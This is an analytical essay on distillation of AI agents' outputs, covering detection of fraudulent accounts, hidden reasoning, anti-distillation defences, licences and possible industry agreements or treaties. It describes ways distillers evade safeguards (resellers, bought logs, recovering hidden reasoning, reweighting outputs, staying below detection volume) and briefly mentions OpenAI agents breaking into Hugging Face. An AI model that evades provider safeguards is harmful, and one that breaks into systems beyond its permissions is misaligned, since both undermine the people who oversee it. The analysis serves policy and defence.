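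Anthropic made the attributions itself. The company says it matched internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which led to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that industry partners confirmed some of its findings. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the campaigns' actual impact very mixed and DeepSeek's use of Claude quite small.

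DeepSeek's researchers rebutted similar allegations in 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. China's commerce ministry rejected later American accusations and replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Inkling shows that American companies do train on Chinese models' outputs, but Kimi K2.5's weights were open, whereas Anthropic is complaining about fraudulent access to a closed model.

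The accusations have since grown. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Finding the accounts

A single request for training data looks much like an ordinary question, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts that exercise the same narrow skill. It also checks for shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

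Distillers can respond by buying access through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Enforcement on this scale suggests that new accounts are easy to get.

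A company can get a model's outputs without opening an account by buying logs from people who used the model legitimately. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this trade as a reason AI companies find distillation hard to stop entirely. The customers who made the logs may have used the model normally, so the provider has no suspicious pattern to find. The trade can also contaminate the training data of a developer that excludes agent training, because a data supplier could buy such logs and resell them without saying where they came from.

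Even a log kept in good faith may list the wrong model. Anthropic claims that, over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If so, those customers' records would list Kimi as the source of text that Claude wrote, and the customers would have no way of knowing.

### Hiding the reasoning

The leading closed models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their developers show users only a summary or nothing. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off.

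Distillers found ways to recover the hidden text by altering the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks that each block of this text arrives with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes stolen transcripts less useful after Anthropic bans the account that collected them.

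The check applies to every customer of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. The check also burdens some honest customers. Many harnesses shorten old messages or swap tools during a long task, and their developers may have to rewrite that code.

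OpenAI introduced a similar link between reasoning and conversation history in its GPT-6.2 models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

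On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data taken in distillation attacks in real traffic by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company measured this by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Presumably it could count only the extraction it detected. Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks these attempts. If that rate applies to single requests, a million legitimate ones could produce up to 1,000 false alarms.

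### What an agent has to show

Anthropic's 90 to 99% figure doesn't cover an agent's visible actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that the technical defences mainly protect reasoning transcripts, which distillers value more than final outputs. Account bans and usage caps also reduce the copying of actions, but the figure doesn't measure that reduction.

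Actions are also much harder to hide. When a customer runs Claude in its own harness, the harness must receive each command in readable form to carry it out. The customer therefore gets the whole trajectory except the private reasoning.

Losing the teacher's reasoning may not matter much for coding. Jiang (2026) found in *DistillGuard* that removing it cut a student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its code generation. This result may not hold for agents, because writing a piece of code is a much shorter task than repairing a repository.

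OpenAI ran a closer test, using a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what a normal user would see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions). After supervised fine-tuning, the first copy usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computing tested and did worse than the second at lower amounts. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. But its study suggests that a company able to do its own reinforcement learning can get much of the benefit from material that every customer receives.

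Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, that summaries and final answers improved a student model about as much as full reasoning did, once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning. Their experiments used small students and math problems.

Even a 99% reduction might leave enough data to train an agent. One per cent of Lambert's lowest estimate is 1.5 billion tokens, at least five times as many as in the 3,000 office trajectories described earlier. Lambert's estimate covers more than reasoning, so this comparison only shows the scale. A distiller that wants a few thousand good runs can stay well below the volume that makes an account look suspicious.

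### Making outputs harder to learn from

Some researchers have tried to change a model's outputs so that people can still use them but a student learns little from them. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a contest. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to a student of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Under their assumptions, the provider's best defence is to make valuable answers rarer, and the student's best response is to give the valuable ones it receives more weight:

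$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's distribution of answers, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is what the provider releases and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is what the student effectively trains on. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\eta$ measure how far each side goes. Putting the first formula into the second gives

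$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v},$$

so if both sides judge value in the same way, a student with $\eta = \lambda$ undoes the defence.

Suppose half of a model's answers are useful to a student, and the provider reduces that share to 20%. The student can restore an even mixture by giving each useful answer four times the weight of a useless one. It still needs 2.5 times as many answers to collect the same number of useful ones, so the defence makes copying harder without preventing it. In tests on mathematics, this kind of reweighting raised students' accuracy by roughly 50% compared with weighting every answer equally.

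Further training can also remove the effect. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a method that alters a teacher model's choice of words to harm student models trained on its answers. Mild versions, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, clearly harmed a small student at first. After reinforcement learning, that student performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only a version that cut the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting damage, and a teacher that weak could not be sold as a product.

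*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lighter method that changes the style of the answers given to suspected distillers while keeping them correct. This offers less protection for an agent's outputs, because a provider can word an explanation in many ways but has much less freedom with a command that has to work.

Altered outputs could harm even a developer that excludes agent training. Techzine reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects a distillation attempt. If a supplier collected mathematics solutions from Fable 5 in a way that triggered this response, the developer could pay for bad solutions without knowing why they were bad.

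### Terms of use and licences

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using their outputs to train competing models. These terms bind the customers who accepted them, but someone who finds a customer's log on a public website may never have done so. The terms also don't distinguish agentic data from other data. A pure reasoner may compete with Claude or ChatGPT, so its developer can't assume it may train on those models' mathematics solutions just because the solutions contain no actions.

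Open-weight licences are often more permissive. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. An honest developer that wants synthetic text therefore has a legal reason to choose open-weight teachers, many of which are agent-trained. It also gains some control, because it can run the teacher itself, switch off the tools and keep complete records.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 permits training on the model's outputs, but anyone who distributes a model created or improved with Llama or its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This rule requires developers to disclose a model's origin, whether they modified Llama's weights directly or distilled its outputs. It already works to some extent, as the name of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B shows.

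A name can hold very little information, though. "Llama" doesn't show whether the new model learned from agent runs or from translated recipes, and a model trained on the outputs of five others can't have a name that begins with all five. The licence also doesn't clearly cover a model trained on the outputs of another model that had itself learned only from Llama's outputs. Compliance is uneven too, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has "Llama" near the end of its name rather than at the start.

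A similar licence for an agentic model could require a provenance label instead of a name. This would give the derived-data rule described earlier some legal force, at least against people who accepted the licence. Enforcement would still depend on somebody noticing a breach and having a reason to sue.

### Sharing information and government action

When a distiller spreads its requests across several companies, no single provider sees the whole campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share technical signs of distillation with other providers. After disrupting a campaign in July 2026 that involved 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, OpenAI also gave its findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the campaign but wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all of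 it. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

Cloud companies complicate this sharing. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Amazon may be able to see a campaign that Anthropic can't. Privacy rules, antitrust law and other legal constraints also limit what competing developers can tell one another.

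The US government took up the issue in April 2026. A memorandum from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, NSTM-4, described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, and outlined planned help for American companies. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed H.R. 8283, a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns.

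In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed "agentic functions" among the skills that DeepSeek had copied. They advised American companies to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers and share information with one another. The advice is voluntary. Because it treats distillation as foreign companies taking from American ones, it does not help an American developer find out whether its own training data came from an agent.

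### Taking and receiving

A company that sells agents wants to stop competitors from taking its agents' skill, while a developer that excludes agent training wants to keep that skill out of its own models, even when someone offers it freely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* counts distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive open-source licence. By this standard, a company may train its reasoner on its own agent's trajectories, even though doing so would break its exclusion of agent training.

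The two aims do overlap. Agent providers that guard their outputs well leave fewer good trajectories for suppliers to resell or for researchers to publish. Their logs could also help an excluding developer. If a provider's privacy rules let it keep and search its logs, it could compare them with fingerprints of a dataset the developer had bought and confirm whether its agent had produced that exact text.

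Hiding a model's reasoning also protects a pure reasoner better than an agent, because a pure reasoner has no trajectories to expose. It still has to show its answers, and Javaheri and colleagues found that answers combined with reasoning summaries are useful to a student model. A developer whose main aim is to avoid strengthening other companies' agents could therefore go beyond current practice and withhold the summaries too, though this would make the model's work harder for customers to check.

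Almost none of these limits apply to open-weight agents. Users run them on their own machines, so the original developer can't ban an account, hide the reasoning or alter the outputs. If the licence is permissive, it also authorises training on the agents' trajectories. For the excluding developer, these models are a source of unlabelled agentic text that no provider monitors.

Open-weight models can also pass on skill that came from a closed model. The three agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. If the agencies are right, some of Claude's skill may have reached K2-Horizon through the trajectories Kimi K3 supplied, without the K2 Team sending Claude a request. By then, Anthropic could not have stopped this, because people could already run Kimi K3 themselves.

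Limits at the source therefore matter most before an open-weight model has learned a capable agent's skills. They can't undo the release of Kimi K2.5 or Inkling, but they may make open-weight agents take longer to match the best closed ones. That delay would weaken premise 2, that agents' outputs and weights become widely available.

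## Agreements that would make the exclusion effective

Companies that sell agents ban distillers' accounts to protect their own products, which helps a developer that excludes agent training only incidentally. An agreement would commit other developers to helping it. Their commitments could range from labeling what their agents write to giving up agent training themselves.

### Four agreements

The table lists four possible agreements, from least to most demanding. The numbers refer to the premises of the argument that the exclusion is symbolic.

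| Agreement | Premise it addresses | Who must join | What a defector gains | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agentic data | 3: a developer can't keep agentic material out | Agent providers, makers of harnesses, data suppliers, dataset hosts | A better price for agent text sold as clean | Spot checks of purchased data; matches with a provider's logs |
| Disclose agent training in every released model | The part of 3 about teachers and starting weights | Everyone who releases models, above all open-weight developers | A secret data mixture; buyers who want a clean base model | Audits; reports from staff; a "clean" model that becomes a good agent after very little adaptation |
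| Share an agent-free data pool and agent-free teachers | 3, for developers that use nothing else | A few developers that can pay for the pool, and an auditor | Use of the pool without paying, or payment in text that an agent wrote | Audits of the pool |
| Limit agent training | 1: others will go on training agents. In time, also 2 and the part of 5 about substitutes | Every developer able to build a competitive agent | The customers that the others gave up | Capable agents on sale; inspections of training |

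A labelling agreement would be useful even with few members, because each supplier that joins adds to the data a developer can safely buy. It wouldn't remove premise 3 completely, since members can't label what non-members write.

If developers disclosed whether their models were agent-trained, they would supply the information most often missing from labels on model-generated data. Disclosure would also help companies that start from published weights and otherwise have only incomplete model cards to rely on.

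The shared pool would contain old copies of the web, newer material from checked sources, and reasoning written by teacher models that never trained on trajectories. One audit of the pool could serve every developer that used it. If a developer trained only on the pool and the audit was sound, premise 3 would be false for that developer, and premise 4, that the leaked material is enough to make an effective agent, would no longer matter.

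Other developers could accept all three agreements and still sell as many agents as before. Outsiders could still put the excluded model in a harness, fine-tune it on trajectories or use another agent, so premise 5 would still hold. Labels, disclosure and a pool would therefore help a developer that wants a trustworthy model for judging agents' actions, but would do little for one that wants to slow the field. An open pool of excellent reasoning might even improve other companies' agents, unless its licence forbade that use.

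Only a limit on agent training would reduce the supply of new agents, but it is also the agreement developers have the strongest reason to break.

### Two kinds of game

Abraham and colleagues, whose model concerns two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, give a condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a more hopeful situation. Let $W$ be the value of coming first, $L$ the value of coming second, and $h$ the harm that both suffer if either one speeds up. If both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and expects $\tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}L$. If one speeds up alone, the cautious one still comes first with probability $x$, which is below a half, and the faster one expects $(1-x)W + xL - h$. Speeding up alone therefore pays if

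$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(W - L) > h.$$

With invented values of 100 for $W$, 20 for $L$ and 0.3 for $x$, the left side is 16. If the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50, though each would get 60 if both held back. If the harm is 25, a country that expects the other to hold back gets 60 by doing the same and only 51 by speeding up. But if it expects the other to speed up, it does better by speeding up too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

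Companies are more likely than countries to face the prisoner's dilemma, because a company counts only the harm it bears itself. If an agent causes damage of 25 and its developer pays for 10 of it, the developer will behave as if $h$ were 10. Making developers liable for what their agents do could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other game.

Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, since each can punish the other's breach later. In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint can last if the race is unlikely to end soon and each side earns more per round when both hold back than when both speed up. Agent developers probably wouldn't meet the second condition on revenue alone, because an industry that sells agents should earn more than one that sells only answers. They would meet it only if the accidents, lawsuits and lost trust that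 agents cause cost them more than the extra sales bring in. Developers also have to detect a breach before they can punish it, which is why the paper emphasizes verification so heavily.

### When joining pays

With more than two developers, an agreement may achieve nothing until enough of them join. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a shared pool costs \$120 million a year and each member pays \$20 million, so it needs at least six members. Ten developers could join, and each would gain \$60 million a year from having the pool.

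Let $B$ be the benefit to one developer, $c$ its cost of joining and $k$ the number of members needed. Suppose first that the members publish the pool, so that everyone can use it. A developer deciding whether to join faces three possibilities:

- Fewer than $k-1$ others join. The pool fails either way, and joining wastes $c$.
- At least $k$ others join. The pool exists either way, and joining again only costs $c$.
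- Exactly $k-1$ others join. The developer's own decision creates the pool, and joining gains $B - c$.

If $p$ is the chance of being the deciding member, joining brings an expected benefit of $pB$ at a certain cost of $c$, so it pays only if

$$pB > c.$$

In the example, the developer is decisive if exactly five of the other nine join. If each joins independently with probability one half, $p$ is 24.6%, and the expected benefit of joining, \$14.8 million, is less than the \$20 million cost. So the developer stays out, although the pool would bring the ten developers \$600 million in benefits for \$120 million.

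The result changes if only members may use the pool. A developer that joins then gets the benefit whenever at least five others join, whether or not it was decisive. The table compares the two designs against the \$20 million cost.

| Chance that each other developer joins | Chance of being the deciding member | Expected benefit of joining, open pool | Expected benefit of joining, members-only pool |
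|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | \$1.0 million | \$1.2 million |
| 50% | 24.6% | \$14.8 million | \$30.0 million |
| 90% | 0.7% | \$0.4 million | \$59.9 million |

With an open pool, a developer doesn't gain by joining, whatever the others do. If the others seem reluctant, the pool will probably fail, and if they seem keen, the developer can leave them to fund it. The members-only pool is an assurance game, in which joining is worthwhile if the others are likely to join but still a mistake if they aren't.

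A conditional commitment removes the danger of joining too early. Each developer signs a promise to pay only if at least five others sign as well. If $q$ is the chance that at least $k-1$ others sign, the developer now expects to pay $qc$ instead of $c$. For the open pool, signing pays if

$$pB > qc.$$

If each of the other developers is 50% likely to sign, the developer should sign, because the expected cost is \$10 million and the expected benefit is \$14.8 million. Signing is also worthwhile at 20%, where the expected cost is only \$0.4 million. It isn't worthwhile at 90%, because the pool will almost certainly exist without this developer's money.

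The agreement could deal with that last case by taking effect only if all ten developers sign. Then every signature is decisive, $p$ equals $q$, and a developer gains by signing whenever $B$ exceeds $c$, but any one developer can block the agreement. The agreement could also keep the pool for members, which makes the expected gain from signing $q(B - c)$. That is positive for any developer whose $B$ exceeds $c$, however likely the others are to sign, so a conditional, members-only pool should attract every such developer.

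An agreement to limit agent training can't reserve its safety benefit for members, because having fewer dangerous agents makes everyone safer, including a developer that refused to join. That developer also gains the members' former customers, so staying out may become more attractive as membership grows.

### Promises that depend on other developers

AI companies have already made similar promises. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) stresses how unusual it is for a market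 leader to offer to halt its most profitable work.

The offer's wording, "expected to", is weaker than a commitment, and the offer doesn't specify how many developers would have to stop or who would check. Anthropic itself says that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A conditional promise on agent training would need the same rules, and a definition of agent training that covers mid-training data as well as reinforcement learning.

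Developers also have to believe that the promise will last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a country could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the obstacles it describes also apply to companies. A promise that is easy to keep today may become worth breaking as the potential gains grow, and the people who made it may leave or change their minds. A developer that gave up agents when they earned little could face both problems a few years later, if agents earn much more and a new chief executive has taken over.

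Patell and Guest discuss a remedy they call tying hands, which raises the penalty for breaking a commitment. For example, each member could deposit money that it would lose if an auditor caught it training agents. The deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If secret agent training is worth \$200 million and auditors would detect it 40% of the time, the deposit must be over \$500 million. At a 10% detection rate, it must be over \$2 billion. Few developers could afford that, so heavy penalties can't easily make up for weak verification.

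### The proposals of 2026

Most of the events that made slowing down AI development a mainstream subject in 2026 involved agents, above all the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the main proposals deal with the speed of AI development in general.

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI company employees' petition for an international framework, singles out AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause now but want the option of one later, with support from a third party. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. These requests concern the pace of development and would leave a developer free to train agents without disclosing where its data came from.

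Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps:

1. Independent evaluators get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Anthropic said it would do this on its own.
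2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where necessary.
3. Governments extend the coordination to authoritarian countries.

None of these steps singles out agent training or requires labels on data. But the evaluators would examine models during training, so they could also check whether a developer had kept a promise to leave out agent training. If other companies adopt the first step, much of the inspection system that an agreement on the exclusion would need will already exist.

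Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. One company's promise led its main rival to match it within days, which is the kind of spiral Glover describes. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

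Musk's remark suggests a weaker limit on agents, under which developers could train them privately but not sell them. Outsiders could check compliance much more easily, because they can test a product on sale. The limit would also keep some agent trajectories from reaching the public. It would not restrict agents that a company runs internally, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord as voluntary, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee as its main elements. The auditor could help a developer that wants its exclusion certified, but none of these elements limits agent training or records where data came from.

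The American and Chinese governments had agreed a few days earlier to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Through that channel, each government might learn that an agent has escaped, but not how its developer trained it. Both governments had reacted coldly to Amodei's essay. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary for an AI newsletter.

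Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them. Legislation matters for any agreement about agents because it can bind developers that would rather not join.

### A treaty that limits computing

The most detailed draft of a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use in training.

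| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or oversight |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | The developer reports all code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Over $10^{23}$, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

The draft's article on training covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no separate rule for agents, but the coalition could create one by leaving imitation of agent trajectories and reinforcement learning with tools off its list of approved techniques. Inspectors would see all the data for a monitored run, so they could also check it for trajectories. But the data would stay confidential, so other developers could not use the inspectors' findings as a provenance label to filter their own data.

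A bigger problem is that turning a reasoner into an agent takes very little computing. As a rule of thumb, training uses about six operations per parameter for each token. Slinko and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student trained on perhaps 160 million tokens, by the earlier estimate. That comes to

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (160 \times 10^6) \approx 3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about a three-hundredth of the amount at which monitoring begins. The draft lets people own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without declaring them. By its estimates of their speed, one such chip could finish the job in about nine hours. Even Kimi-Dev's mid-training, at 72 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The developer would need approval for a run of that size, but it falls below the ban.

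The draft would meanwhile stop developers from training strong new reasoners. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three times the limit. A pure reasoner as large as the leading models would be illegal, and so would a guardrail such as Scientist AI at that scale, unless the coalition exempted it as a safe use. The draft is this broad because Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence of any kind. But limits on computing are a poor substitute for limits on agent training, because they would prohibit the large reasoner that the exclusion allows while permitting the small training run that turns an existing reasoner into an agent.

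Chip monitoring could also miss some agent training on large clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest distinguishing training from ordinary use partly by how much data passes between chips, since training needs faster connections. But in reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into the model's own attempts at tasks, which look like ordinary use. Inspectors would probably have to rerun parts of the declared work, which the draft also proposes, and someone would have to make sure that the developer had declared everything.

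Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency. Labels and disclosure of agent training would fit into the early stages and give governments some practice in checking what developers report.

### Antitrust law

Some of these agreements could be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But as Felstead explains, when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A promise by rival developers to stop training agents looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

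In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers stop work on a model when it fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. They describe four versions. Felstead thinks purely voluntary pausing raises little legal concern, because the developers haven't agreed to anything. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. An arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. The fourth version makes pausing a legal duty, so developers who paused would be complying with the law, not conspiring.

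To be effective, a conditional promise not to train agents would need named partners, inspections and penalties, all of which a plaintiff could use in court as evidence of an agreement. The court may not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. He allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

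Labels and disclosure should be much safer, because they are standards for describing data and models and don't limit anyone's output. Developers would still have to avoid exchanging commercial secrets. A shared pool resembles a joint research project. Restricting it to members prevents free riding, but the excluded developers could complain. Charging every developer the same price for access might address both concerns.

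Critics of pacing suspect that agreements would mainly protect the companies that make them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. The critics would be right if a limit on agent training exempted agents already on sale, because the companies selling them would keep their products while nobody could develop a better one. A fairer limit would cover existing agents too, but the companies with the most to lose would then have less reason to sign.

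A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also bind developers that refuse to join an agreement, which is why Amodei prefers regulation of all leading American AI companies. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress would pass such a law soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could at least clarify what developers can safely agree to.

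### Outsiders and models already released

Congress can't bind developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. These estimates are about AI in general, but they give a rough idea of how long a limit on agents could delay replacements.

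An open-weight developer outside the agreement does more damage than a closed one, because anyone can run its agents and sell the text they produce. The pool's managers can keep their guarantee by refusing recent text from unknown sources, though they lose some useful material. Labels are less robust, since any unlabelled document might come from an outsider's agent. Chinese developers may find labels easier to accept than limits, because their government already requires hidden marks on AI-made content.

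No agreement can recall the models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their $10^{24}$ limit in mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They accept that governments can't stop people from using these models and aim only to prevent large amounts of further training. Even the strictest limit would therefore leave capable agents such as Kimi K2.5 and Inkling in use, and could only prevent better ones from being trained.

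An agreement to limit agent training would also have to control reasoners. If members kept publishing the weights of increasingly strong reasoners, outsiders could convert each new one into an agent with a training run too small for any inspector to notice. The agreement would therefore need a second rule about which reasoners members may publish, and that rule would restrict developers that had never trained an agent.
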